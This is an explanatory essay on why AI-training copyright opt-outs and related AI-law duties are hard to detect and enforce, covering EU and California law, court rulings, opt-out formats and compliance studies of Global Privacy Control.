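# Legal rights that cannot yet be technically enforced, and what they imply for AI oversight law

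## What a legal right needs before it can be enforced

Since 2019 the European Union and several American states have passed laws that give people rights against developers of artificial intelligence or put duties on those developers. An artist may forbid the use of a picture as training data. A developer may have to publish a summary of its model's training data, mark machine-made images, or report accidents. Many of these rights and duties concern events inside a company, where neither the regulator nor the people the law protects can easily look. This raises the questions of what such laws achieve while nobody can reliably check compliance, and whether legislators should wait until somebody can.

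EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of text or data to find patterns, and EU courts have so far taken TDM to include AI training. Article 4(3) of the 2019 EU Copyright Directive lets copyright holders exclude a work from that permission by expressly reserving it, which is known as a TDM opt-out. Suppose a photographer in the EU validly opts out the pictures on a website, and a year later a company releases an image generator. The photographer can enter prompts and study the results, but a model seldom reproduces a given training picture, and the company does not disclose its training data. The photographer therefore has no way to learn whether the company ignored the opt-out.

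A right in this condition is a paper right. It is valid in law, but the holder and the regulator usually cannot detect or prove a breach. *Copyright Infringement by Large Language Models in the EU* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2025) cites the Hamburg case of Kneschke v LAION as a sign of how fragile the opt-out is. The photographer in that case could at least point to the dataset, because LAION had made it public, which commercial developers rarely do.

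### The enforcement chain

Enforcing a right against a company that would rather ignore it takes four steps, which make up the enforcement chain: somebody states the right, somebody detects a breach, somebody proves the breach, and a sanction follows. If any step fails, the right has no effect on the company.

A website owner can state the right just by adding a line to robots.txt, a text file used to ask automated visitors not to fetch certain pages.

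It is sometimes easy for an author to detect that a model was trained on their work. Researchers showed in 2025 that Meta's language model Llama 3.1 could reproduce whole chapters of copyrighted novels, including *Harry Potter*, almost word for word. A novelist whose book is reproduced this way only has to prompt the model and read the output. Most authors will never get such evidence. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can memorise a text without ever repeating it, and that even people who try to extract training data recover only part of it.

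Proof is even harder. Suppose a chatbot recites a paragraph from a newspaper that has opted out. Dozens of other pages may quote the same paragraph, and the developer may say the model learned it from them. Shen and colleagues cite this kind of overlap between sources as one reason tests on a finished model give uncertain results. Innocent developers may lack evidence too. According to Scharrenberg and Sun, even a well-intentioned company often cannot prove that a given work was absent from its training data.

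To obtain a sanction, a photographer with good proof still needs a court where bringing the claim costs less than the picture is worth, or a regulator with the power to fine.

The early steps deserve the most attention because most injuries that never become legal disputes drop out there. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981) traced the process in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*. The injured person first has to recognise the injury ("naming"), then hold someone responsible ("blaming"), then ask them for a remedy ("claiming"). Only a small fraction of injuries get through all three steps. In their example, asbestosis, shipyard workers used to take it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath, and claims for compensation began only once they came to see their breathing as a problem. Kritzer, who studies how lawsuits develop, calls this first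 hurdle the "recognition barrier".

The shipyard workers had a symptom, but a photographer whose picture is used for training has none, so the injury is harder to recognize than almost any that Felstiner and colleagues had in mind. Felstiner and colleagues also warned reformers that cheaper courts and free legal advice help people at the late stages, and so mostly benefit those who already know they have a grievance. Likewise, a simpler claims procedure or a bigger fine in AI law doesn't help a photographer who can't detect that the picture was used.

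### Law in books and law in action

Legal thinkers have long discussed the gap between a rule and its effects. The American jurist Roscoe Pound gave this gap its usual name in a 1910 article, "Law in Books and Law in Action", which Prune Decoux has translated into French (Decoux, in *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique*). Pound contrasted the rules that are supposed to govern dealings between people with the rules that actually do. The law in the textbooks of the day protected prisoners from interrogation before trial. In practice, the police questioned ordinary suspects harshly and sometimes brutally, while rich suspects with lawyers received the protection described in the textbooks.

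Pound blamed outdated legal thinking and over-rigid statutes, but thought poor administration was perhaps the most direct cause. Much of the law in the books had no effect because the machinery for applying it was too slow, cumbersome and expensive. A petty case could be tried before a justice of the peace, tried again from the start on appeal, and then reviewed by a supreme court. Pound advised rewriting the law in the books so that practice could conform to it, and providing quick, cheap and effective ways to apply it.

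That diagnosis only partly fits AI law. In most of Pound's examples, someone in authority knew the facts. The police knew what they had done in the interrogation room, and the jury had heard the evidence before it disregarded the law. With a paper right, even diligent, well-funded officials may not know that anything happened. Shen and colleagues describe an "enforcement gap" between the disclosures that AI laws require and actual compliance. Pound drew the same contrast, but here the facts are also hidden from officials.

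### The AI Act and SB 53

The EU AI Act, one of two laws that come up often in this debate, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since August 2024. It bans a few practices, sets requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring, and requires companies to tell people about some kinds of AI-generated content. Articles 53 to 55 deal separately with general-purpose AI providers, companies that place a broadly capable AI model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that these providers have separate rules because their models can do many different tasks and other firms build a wide range of systems on top of them. The definition of a provider in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* also covers companies that offer their models for free.

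These providers must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law (including opt-outs), and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them. It has had the power to investigate and fine them since 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

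California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it protects whistleblowing employees. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

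### What a fine is worth when detection is rare

How much do such penalties deter? The standard way to think about it comes from the economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that Becker reprinted in 1974. Becker set aside special theories of the criminal mind and assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and resources on something else. If an offence brings in Y, the penalty is f and the probability of conviction is p, the expected utility of the offence is

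p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U measures how much the offender values a given sum. A risk-neutral offender, one who values a certain euro and an even chance of two euros alike, can drop the U, and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. Measure Y as the gain over obeying the law, and such a firm complies only if

**probability of being caught × penalty > gain from the breach.**

Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a general-purpose AI provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. If the chance of detection is 1%, and every detected breach draws the full fine, the expected cost is €3 million. If licensing the works it took would have cost the company €20 million, breaking the law leaves it €17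 million better off on average. To remove that profit, the chance of detection would have to rise to about 6.7%, or the fine to €2 billion, which is a fifth of turnover and far more than the Act allows.

The chance of a fine can be as low as 1% even when each step of enforcement succeeds much more often than that. Becker defined p as the share of all offences that end in conviction, so it depends on every step of the enforcement chain after the first. If outsiders detect one breach in ten, can prove one in five of those, and half the proven cases end in a fine, the chance that a breach leads to a fine is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1%. Doubling any one of these rates deters as much as doubling the fine. If any of them is zero, the size of the fine makes no difference.

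Improving detection costs money, while writing a larger fine into a statute costs almost nothing, so legislators are always tempted to raise the fine instead. Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, society could in theory save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few very severely. He thought this was a likely reason why eighteenth- and nineteenth-century states combined severe sentences with low rates of capture. He also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are so severe. In AI law, this approach is further limited because statutes cap the fine. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of a company above its $500 million threshold, and at a 1% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most $10,000 per violation.

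The formula is only approximate. A company that dislikes risk will give a 1% chance of losing €300 million more weight than a certain loss of €3 million, so it will comply more than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out reputation, professional norms and private lawsuits, though Becker's full model partly covered such factors with a catch-all variable that included a person's willingness to break the law. These factors can matter a great deal, and damages in a large copyright suit may exceed any regulator's fine. But reputation and lawsuits depend on detection just as fines do, because customers cannot punish a breach they never hear of, and the photographer cannot sue over one. Professional norms can work without detection. An engineer who respects robots.txt as a matter of professional conduct will continue to do so when nobody is watching, and an employee who objects to a breach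 may be the only way that outsiders learn of it.

### Machine-readable and machine-checkable

Much of the effort to make AI rights effective has gone into making them machine-readable, so that software can find and interpret them. This is useful because no developer can have lawyers read the terms of a billion web pages, but it establishes only what the company ought to do. A duty is machine-checkable when software can test whether the company complied, with known error rates, using evidence the company cannot secretly alter. The error rates matter because a test that wrongly flags one in five compliant firms will not persuade a judge. The evidence requirement rules out, for example, a log that the company keeps on its own servers and can edit before an inspection.

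A robots.txt file is machine-readable, and a website's owner can partly check whether crawlers obey it. The site's server records each visit, so the owner can see when a crawler that gives its real name fetches a forbidden page. A crawler using a false name is harder to catch, and the log doesn't show copies that the developer obtained from someone else. Once the picture is in the company's storage, no record held by outsiders shows whether a training run used it. Scharrenberg and Sun argue that without a standard EU system for opt-outs, respecting them remains "a best-effort exercise rather than auditable compliance". A standard would help companies that mean to comply, but on its own it would give the photographer no new information about companies that don't.

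A rule can also be technically testable even if it is written in ordinary prose. A statute can state a drink-driving limit this way, and police can check compliance at the roadside using a breathalyser with a known margin of error.

### What is missing when a right stays on paper

Sometimes there is no agreed way to state the right. The Copyright Directive lets rightsholders reserve their rights "in an appropriate manner" but prescribes no common format, so they variously use robots.txt files, tags in a page's code, signals from the web server and clauses in the terms of service. A developer that obeys one and overlooks another can claim, perhaps truthfully, to have acted in good faith. The AI Act's requirement for a "sufficiently detailed" training summary had the same weakness, since the phrase alone does not specify how much detail is enough. Lawmakers and standards bodies can fix such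 gaps without any advance in computer science.

In other cases the rule is clear enough, but nobody outside the company can see a breach. Shen and colleagues note that questioning a model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the developer paid its data workers what it reported. They suggest that consumers, workers or data vendors who know the published account is false may have to prompt a check. Better tests would help in some of these cases, but in others only the company's records or an insider's account can reveal the breach.

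Even when the evidence exists, a right cannot be enforced unless some body is able to act on it. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI providers began to apply in August 2025, but *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines for another year. During that year, even a fully documented breach of those duties could not have led to a Commission fine. Enforcement also requires staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. If an office can open only a few cases at a time, a sanction is unlikely even when the evidence is strong.

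## How a copyright holder can opt out of AI training

Seven years after the Copyright Directive, courts and engineers still disagree about what a copyright holder has to write, and where, to keep a work out of AI training, even though stating a right should be the easiest step in enforcing it.

### What Article 4 allows

Copying a protected work normally requires permission. The Directive makes two exceptions for TDM. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research, and copyright holders cannot opt out of it. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for TDM, even for profit. A company may therefore copy a picture from a public web page, but may not bypass a paywall to get it.

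A copyright holder who opts out under Article 4(3) must do so "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for works publicly available online. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) confirms that an AI developer then needs the holder's authorisation to mine those works. If the copyright holder has not opted out, the developer may mine the works without asking, even when the holder has never heard of the rule.

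A Munich court read the exception more narrowly in GEMA v OpenAI (2025). According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database, the court held that the exception covers copies a company makes while assembling a training dataset, but not those it makes while training the model. If that view survives the pending appeal, developers will need licences for copies made in training even when nobody has opted out. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet interpreted Article 4, but could do so in Like Company v Google, which was still before it in July 2026.

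### From the opt-out to a duty on AI companies

The Directive leaves copyright holders to sue companies that ignore their opt-outs. The AI Act added a duty that a regulator supervises. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a copyright policy that covers how they identify and respect opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Because the duty concerns the policy, a provider with no means of finding opt-outs should be in breach even if nobody can show that it copied a particular picture.

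The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for complying with the Act, goes into more detail. Five of its 40 measures deal with copyright, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. Companies that sign the Code promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt and to respect other machine-readable formats that a standards organisation has adopted or that interested parties have agreed on in an EU-level process. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had committed signatories only to "best efforts" with these other formats. Most of the largest American and European model developers have signed, and the AI Office supervises the rest under the Act itself.

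The Code specifies which formats companies should look for, but the Directive lets copyright holders use any appropriate format. In a consultation text reproduced by the think tank Open Future (2026), the Commission acknowledged that the formats under discussion do not affect copyright holders' right to reserve their rights by other appropriate means. A photographer can therefore make a valid reservation in a format that no company has promised to read.

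### What courts accept as machine-readable

The fullest ruling so far is Kneschke v LAION. LAION, a German non-profit, built a public dataset of 5.85 billion links to pictures, each with a caption. In 2021 it downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website to check with software whether its caption matched. Under the agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, visitors were not allowed to "use automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site.

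Hamburg's regional court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024 under the research exception. It also suggested that the agency's terms might be machine-readable, since modern AI can work out what a sentence means, but it left the point open, as *Landmark Court Decision in the EU* explains.

The appeal court had to be more definite, because it also examined the general exception in Article 4. In its ruling of 10 December 2025, summarised in Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), it accepted that Kneschke could rely on the agency's reservation but found that the reservation lacked the required form. Software must be able to interpret the text, not just capture it, so that an automated process leaves the work out.

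The agency's sentence failed this test because the photo was copied in 2021. According to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, Kneschke had not shown that software in the second half of 2021 could understand such a sentence, and the court noted that generative AI able to do so reached the public only in late 2022. Paul Keller, in Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), doubts that a court would decide the same way on identical facts from 2025. If Keller is right, the same sentence in a website's terms could have no effect against a copy made in 2021 but be binding against one made in 2025, and nobody knows when in between that changed.

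The court also held that a company relying on the exception must prove there was no valid reservation, but that the copyright holder must first set out that one existed and what form it took. The holder therefore has to keep evidence of what the website looked like on the day of the copying, usually without knowing which day that was.

Kneschke would have lost even with a valid opt-out, because the court held that the research exception also covered LAION, even though companies can use the dataset too. But LAION's dataset holds only links, so a company that uses it must download the pictures itself, and an opt-out can apply to that download. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*.

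DPG Media and other Dutch newspaper publishers made a different mistake and lost their case against HowardsHome, a service that reused articles from their news feeds. In October 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that a reservation of rights over online content must take a form such as metadata or tags, according to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025). The publishers had robots.txt files, but TechnoLlama's *Can a Dutch case about RSS teach us anything about AI copyright* explains that these opted out only of certain AI bots, which left HowardsHome free to keep reusing their articles. The case was under appeal in April 2026, according to CMS's summary.

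For a few months, a Danish ruling supported the opposite view. BoligPortal, a rental housing site, had forbidden text and data mining in a privacy policy linked at the bottom of its front page. In October 2025 the Maritime and Commercial High Court accepted this as machine-readable because the policy was part of the site's HTML code (Hogan Lovells' *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Maritime and Commercial High Court)* explains the reasoning). But nearly all text on the web is in HTML, so by this reasoning almost any sentence on a public page would count as machine-readable.

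The Eastern High Court overturned the decision on 12 May 2026. Hogan Lovells' *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Eastern High Court)* reports that the court applied practically the same test as the Hamburg court, asking whether the automated processes typically used in scraping would recognise the opt-out and refrain from using the content. A further appeal is pending. For now, the courts in Amsterdam, Hamburg and Copenhagen agree that a copyright holder should write the opt-out in a form crawlers can recognise rather than in legal prose, but a higher court could still overturn any of the three rulings.

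### Signals tied to a web address

The most common way of writing for crawlers is robots.txt. A site that wants to keep out GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, adds two lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

In a robots.txt file, the slash in "Disallow: /" stands for the whole site. A site can also list single folders, and it needs a separate entry for each crawler it wants to treat differently, which is difficult when the owner doesn't know which crawlers are visiting. BDK Advokati's *BoligPortal v. ReData* describes how BoligPortal could not use robots.txt to exclude an unknown bot, because the entry requires the bot's name. An asterisk in place of the name applies to every crawler, including those of search engines, which most sites need.

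A robots.txt file doesn't physically stop crawlers. A federal judge in New York compared it to a lawn sign in a case brought by the publisher Ziff Davis, according to MLex's *In loss for web publishers, US judge deems robots.txt weak*. The file has more legal weight in the EU, where Article 4 withdraws the permission to copy once the owner has validly opted out, but crawlers may still ignore it.

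The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) follows the wording of European law more closely. The site's server sends one extra line along with a page:

```
tdm-reservation: 1
```

This reserves TDM against every visitor, so the owner doesn't need to know any crawler's name. French publishers developed the protocol in a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), but the W3C has not made it a standard. Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026) puts its use at under 3%. Bitkom also objects that the signal is all or nothing and may contradict a more detailed robots.txt file. For example, a newspaper that has licensed its articles to one AI company might admit that company's crawler in robots.txt while telling every visitor that TDM is reserved. Bitkom is the German digital industry's association, and its members include almost all the large global technology companies, so it largely represents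 the firms that would have to read these signals.

Both formats apply to a web address, so they don't cover copies of a work elsewhere, even though copyright still protects those copies. Suppose the photographer from the first section sells a picture to a newspaper, and a reader copies it to a blog. The photographer's robots.txt file covers only the photographer's own site. A crawler will find the picture on the blog with no opt-out, and the blogger has no reason to add one.

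Many authors have no website of their own. Kneschke depended on terms drafted by a stock agency, and a novelist cannot edit an online bookshop's robots.txt. A site's owner may also want the opposite of what the author wants. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. Its draft *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026) warns that a preference in robots.txt implies only that it comes from the server. A crawler's operator cannot learn from it what the author of a particular picture wants.

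### Signals tied to the work

An opt-out can travel with the picture if it sits inside the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a format for signed records of where an image or recording came from. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) has extended it so that creators can add statements of their own, such as this one:

```
"cawg.ai_generative_training": { "use": "notAllowed" }
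```

The reservation reaches the newspaper's and the blogger's sites if they leave the file intact, but publishing software commonly discards such metadata when it resizes a picture, and screenshots don't include it. A signature also shows only who signed, so someone who signs another person's photograph produces a record that looks as genuine as the photographer's own. Bitkom counted fewer than 50 images signed with a C2PA opt-out and called adoption "statistically non-existent".

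CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, wants the EU to recognise an older format, the metadata standard of the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). Newsrooms and agencies have used it for more than 20 years to store rights information in image files. It is therefore much more widely used than C2PA, but software can accidentally strip it just as easily.

A crawler reads robots.txt before it fetches anything else, but it has to download a picture to read an opt-out embedded in the picture's metadata. By the time the company can learn of the objection, it has already made a copy, so the opt-out can only prevent later uses, such as training.

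A central registry would avoid the problem of stripped metadata by recognising the work itself. Software computes a short code, or fingerprint, from the content of a picture or text, so that near-identical copies get matching codes even after someone renames or converts the file. The copyright holder registers the code. A developer computes codes for everything it has collected and removes the matches. No EU registry exists yet, but an entry in one might look like this invented example, which starts with an International Standard Content Code (ISCC):

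```
ISCC:KEC... | TDM reserved | 3 March 2027 | Jane Doe
```

A study for the Commission found in July 2026 that such a registry is technically feasible (Preiss, 2026, *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*). It proposed starting with a pilot in which a central search tool would connect registers kept by industry or national bodies. The registry would help where metadata is missing, but according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, it would not decide who owns a work. *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining*, from the Greek copyright office OPI, adds that the registry would complement the existing formats rather than replace them.

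Bitkom considers ISCC fingerprints outdated and prone to collisions, in which different works get matching codes. It argues that even a modest error rate produces an enormous number of errors at the scale of the web. In a collection the size of LAION's, a false match for one picture in a thousand would wrongly remove 5.85 million pictures, though the developer would still have 99.9% of its data. Missed matches are worse for the photographer, because each one leaves a reserved picture in the collection.

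Fraud may be the harder problem. Bitkom points out that a private registry run by the company Spawning does not verify ownership, so anyone can register someone else's work. A public registry that doesn't judge ownership would need another way to settle disputes.

A registry would also burden the people it is meant to protect. The British government considered one as part of a plan for an opt-out system like the EU's. Respondents to its consultation objected that individual creators could not opt out across every platform and copy, and the government shelved the plan. The Berne Convention also limits what the EU could require, because it bars countries from making foreign authors' copyright depend on registration. The Commission says that its study is meant to avoid any circumvention of that treaty. An optional registry could still be useful in court, because a dated entry would help a photographer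 show that a reservation existed on a given day, which is part of what the Hamburg court required.

### The Commission's unfinished list

The Commission has been trying to narrow the choice of opt-out formats. From 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, it consulted on which formats AI companies should have to respect in addition to robots.txt. CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* reports that the Commission planned to use workshops to seek general agreement on the formats, then publish a list and review it at least every two years. To qualify, a format had to be technically practical and widely used.

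The consultation covered seven opt-out formats, including TDMRep, C2PA and several registries, and revealed strong disagreement, according to CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*. A workshop on 2 June 2026 did not resolve the disagreement. Boniface de Champris (2026) reports in *Copyright & AI* that the Commission then postponed a second workshop. De Champris was writing for a site run by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta.

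De Champris complains that the Commission shut technology trade associations out of the workshops, while CEPIC, itself a trade association, took part. De Champris considers none of the seven formats suitable and says TDMRep and CAWG would be unworkable. Making them compulsory, de Champris argues, would raise costs and fragment the web, so the Commission should leave the matter to international standards bodies such as the IETF. CCIA's European branch and Google also paid for a study, Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM equation* (2026), which claims that €600 billion of Europe's potential gains from AI depend on TDM.

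CEPIC argues that recognising formats that already work would avoid delay and protect copyright holders' income. Its members sell pictures for display on other people's websites, where the members' robots.txt files have no effect. Technology companies would prefer a single signal that their crawlers already read. Each side is largely right about the weaknesses of the other's format, so no single format is likely to be enough.

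The low adoption figures are weaker evidence of the formats' quality than they look. A photographer has little reason to sign pictures with an opt-out that no AI company reads, and the Code doesn't oblige companies to read a format without a standards body's approval until that format is widely used. While each side waits for the other, good and bad formats alike will have few users. The Commission could break the deadlock by listing a format before it is popular, but its own criteria make that awkward. In October 2026 *Key Issues* (2026) by Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the widely used free copyright licences, still summed up the position as "No agreed standard" and called for a standard and an EU registry.

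### The shared training token

The IETF has been working on a common signal too. A workshop in September 2024 heard that AI crawlers treated robots.txt in considerably different ways, as the IAB, the Internet Architecture Board, recorded. The IETF then set up a working group called AI Preferences. The group divided the job between a vocabulary, which defines what a site can refuse, and a set of rules for attaching those refusals to web pages. Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *AI Preference Attachment*, proposed a new kind of line for robots.txt:

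```
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The vocabulary proved harder, and Keller, who co-edits it, wrote in December 2025 that work had largely stalled since the summer. The draft defined two terms, and neither was close to consensus. Meanwhile, others went ahead without the IETF. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare launched its own extension of robots.txt in September 2025, and a collective backed mainly by American publishers and content delivery networks released a format called Really Simple Licensing that December. Cooper, a former IETF chair who now directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, writes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that the IETF group has since come closer to agreeing on "AI training" and "search". It is still arguing about uses after training, such as a chatbot looking up a page to answer a question.

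On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a simpler design to the IETF. It uses the ordinary layout of robots.txt but puts a purpose where the crawler's name would normally go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces Kelley's example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

These lines refuse AI training for the whole site except the press kit. The site no longer has to keep up with the names of new crawlers from participating companies. Kelley stresses in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* that the design leaves the grammar of robots.txt unchanged. Cooper sees this as the design's main advantage over the working group's own line, because many existing crawlers could read it sooner.

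Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support the same day. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, and Google plans to follow early that year. OpenAI has said only "in the coming months", and Anthropic has begun to implement the token. Meta has made no commitment. All four backers train AI models. Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone may submit one. But Google and Microsoft together hold almost the entire web search market, and Cooper expects that the token could become the de facto standard whatever the working group decides.

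*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' coalition, who called the firms' joint support for the token "the antithesis" of the standards process. Springer also objects that training remains allowed unless a site opts out. That is already the rule in the EU under the exception in Article 4 of its copyright directive, but in countries without such an exception, the token could make a site's failure to opt out look like consent.

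The token also covers less than many publishers want. It has no setting for search or for chatbots that retrieve pages while answering, although retrieval now matters in some licensing deals. At Google, refusing training will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages. Microsoft will let sites decide separately about training and about appearing in such answers.

European courts may also find the token's wording too narrow. Kelley's token mentions only AI training, and the Hamburg appeal court noted that the stock agency's terms never mentioned text and data mining (TDM). LAION had copied Kneschke's picture to check a caption, which Keller says is not what people commonly understand as training. An organisation that did the same today could argue that the token didn't apply, whereas TDMRep reserves all TDM by name.

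Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that sells advertising for independent publishers, called the token "window dressing". The four companies have not promised to stop buying material from outside scrapers or to stop using Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. A picture could still reach a training set through either route, even if a company's own crawler obeyed the token. Bannister still thought the token was worth having as "one other arrow" in a publisher's quiver.

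## Browser privacy opt-outs, where outsiders can test compliance

Web users can use a browser signal to tell websites not to sell their data to advertisers. In California, the signal is standardised, the law makes it binding, and anyone with a browser can observe how websites respond. These three features should make it the easiest digital opt-out to enforce, and no opt-out from AI training yet has all of them.

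### Do Not Track

Advertising companies follow people from site to site, mostly with cookies, small files that they store in a visitor's browser and read later. Developers began work in 2009 on Do Not Track, a browser setting that sent every site a request to stop tracking the user. The setting was a simple yes or no, whereas an older system, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, had needed websites to publish their privacy policies in machine-readable form, and few did.

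*Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failure of Do Not Track to the law. California required sites only to disclose whether they complied with the signal, so a site could legally ignore it by saying so. Sites that complied gave up income from targeted advertising, while competitors that ignored the signal kept theirs.

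Do Not Track may still have some use where a court is willing to enforce it. Zimmeck, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android* that a Berlin court has required LinkedIn to respect the signal, but they say it remains to be seen whether other courts will follow.

### How Global Privacy Control works

Global Privacy Control (GPC), the successor to Do Not Track, is just as simple technically, but the law requires many businesses to honor it. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in effect since 2020, lets residents tell a business to stop selling their personal information or sharing it for targeted advertising. A "sale" includes any exchange for something valuable, even without payment. The Act covers companies that have annual revenue above $25 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or earn at least half their revenue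 from such data. Since January 2021, these companies have had to treat GPC as a valid opt-out request. Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey now require the same.

Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo have a GPC setting, and Chrome users can install an extension. Once a person turns it on, the browser adds one line to every request it sends:

```
Sec-GPC: 1
```

Suppose a Californian with this setting opens a newspaper's website, and the page contains code from an advertising company. The newspaper must stop selling the reader's data and tell the advertising company about the opt-out. One common way to tell the company is the US Privacy String, a four-character code that advertising companies can read in the browser. If the string was `1YNN` before the signal, it should become `1YYN`, because the third character records whether the reader has opted out. The advertising company should then discard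 the reader's personal data and choose an advertisement without it.

All of this passes through the visitor's browser, so a researcher can load the page with and without the signal and compare the results. The law firm Freshfields' *OOPS! States Crack Down on Opt-Out Preference Signal Compliance* (2025) warns companies that any consumer with a browser extension can do the same, whereas outsiders cannot check a duty such as a security audit. But outsiders cannot see data that the newspaper's server sends directly to the advertising company's server.

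### What websites do with the signal

Hausladen and colleagues tested 11,708 popular websites in December 2023, February 2024 and April 2024. Their software visited each site from a Los Angeles internet address and recorded the information the site was giving advertisers, before and after sending the GPC signal and reloading the page. They examined four "privacy strings": the US Privacy String, the advertising industry's more elaborate replacement for it, a cookie from the compliance software company OneTrust, and a public file indicating that a site supports GPC. When they checked 100 sites by hand, they found no errors in the software's readings of the first three.

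About 90% of the sites contained code from the kinds of companies that usually buy or collect personal data, but only about a third of those sites used any of the four strings. Among the sites that did, the share that recorded the opt-out in every string they used was 44% in December, 43% in February and 45% in April. A similar share recorded it in none, and the remaining tenth or so recorded it in only some.

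These rates are low for a legal duty, but they are far higher than in a 2022 test of 464 sites, where only 12% respected the signal. The two samples differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Charatan and Birrell (2023), in *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back*, also found a rise when they visited 25,000 sites every month for a year. But 24% of the sites that had offered a "do not sell" link stopped offering any opt-out that year. California had just raised the Act's threshold from 50,000 consumers to 100,000, which released some smaller sites from the duty.

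Such figures are hard to turn into a count of lawbreakers. Outsiders can't see a company's accounts or count its Californian visitors, so Hausladen and colleagues had to estimate from web traffic which sites the Act covers. They estimated that it covered between 47% and 62% of the sites with advertising code in December 2023. If a string doesn't change, the site probably failed to pass on the request, though it may have used some other method that the software didn't recognise. A changed string doesn't prove compliance either, because a site can update its string and go on selling the data, as Charatan and Birrell point out.

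Some failures were accidents. The advertising company Raptive had put its GPC check in the wrong file, so the check ran too late on a new visitor's first page. The researchers' software reloaded each site only once after sending the signal, so it counted all 192 Raptive sites as failures. Raptive corrected the error when the researchers reported it. If those sites are counted as compliant, the share of sites that recorded an opt-out from sale in the industry's newer string in April 2024 rises from 15% to 36%.

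### Phone apps

The CCPA also applies to apps, but Android has no GPC setting. Zimmeck and colleagues therefore ran two experiments. In July and August 2025 they examined 100 popular apps whose privacy policies said Californians had a right to opt out. Only 48 offered a way to do so, and 10 of those required the user to fill in a form. Another 45 only linked to the privacy policy, and seven had neither an opt-out nor a link.

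The missing setting comes closer to showing a breach than any count of strings, because the companies had accepted that the law applied to them and anyone can see that the setting is missing. An app that obeyed automatic signals could argue that it needs no setting of its own, but the other experiment gives that defence little support.

In October 2023 the researchers ran 1,811 apps on a test phone and inserted the GPC signal into the apps' internet traffic. Many of the apps told Vungle, an advertising network, whether the user had opted out, and the signal made practically no difference to what they reported. Without it, 339 apps reported the user as opted in and 23 as opted out. With it, the numbers were 341 and 23.

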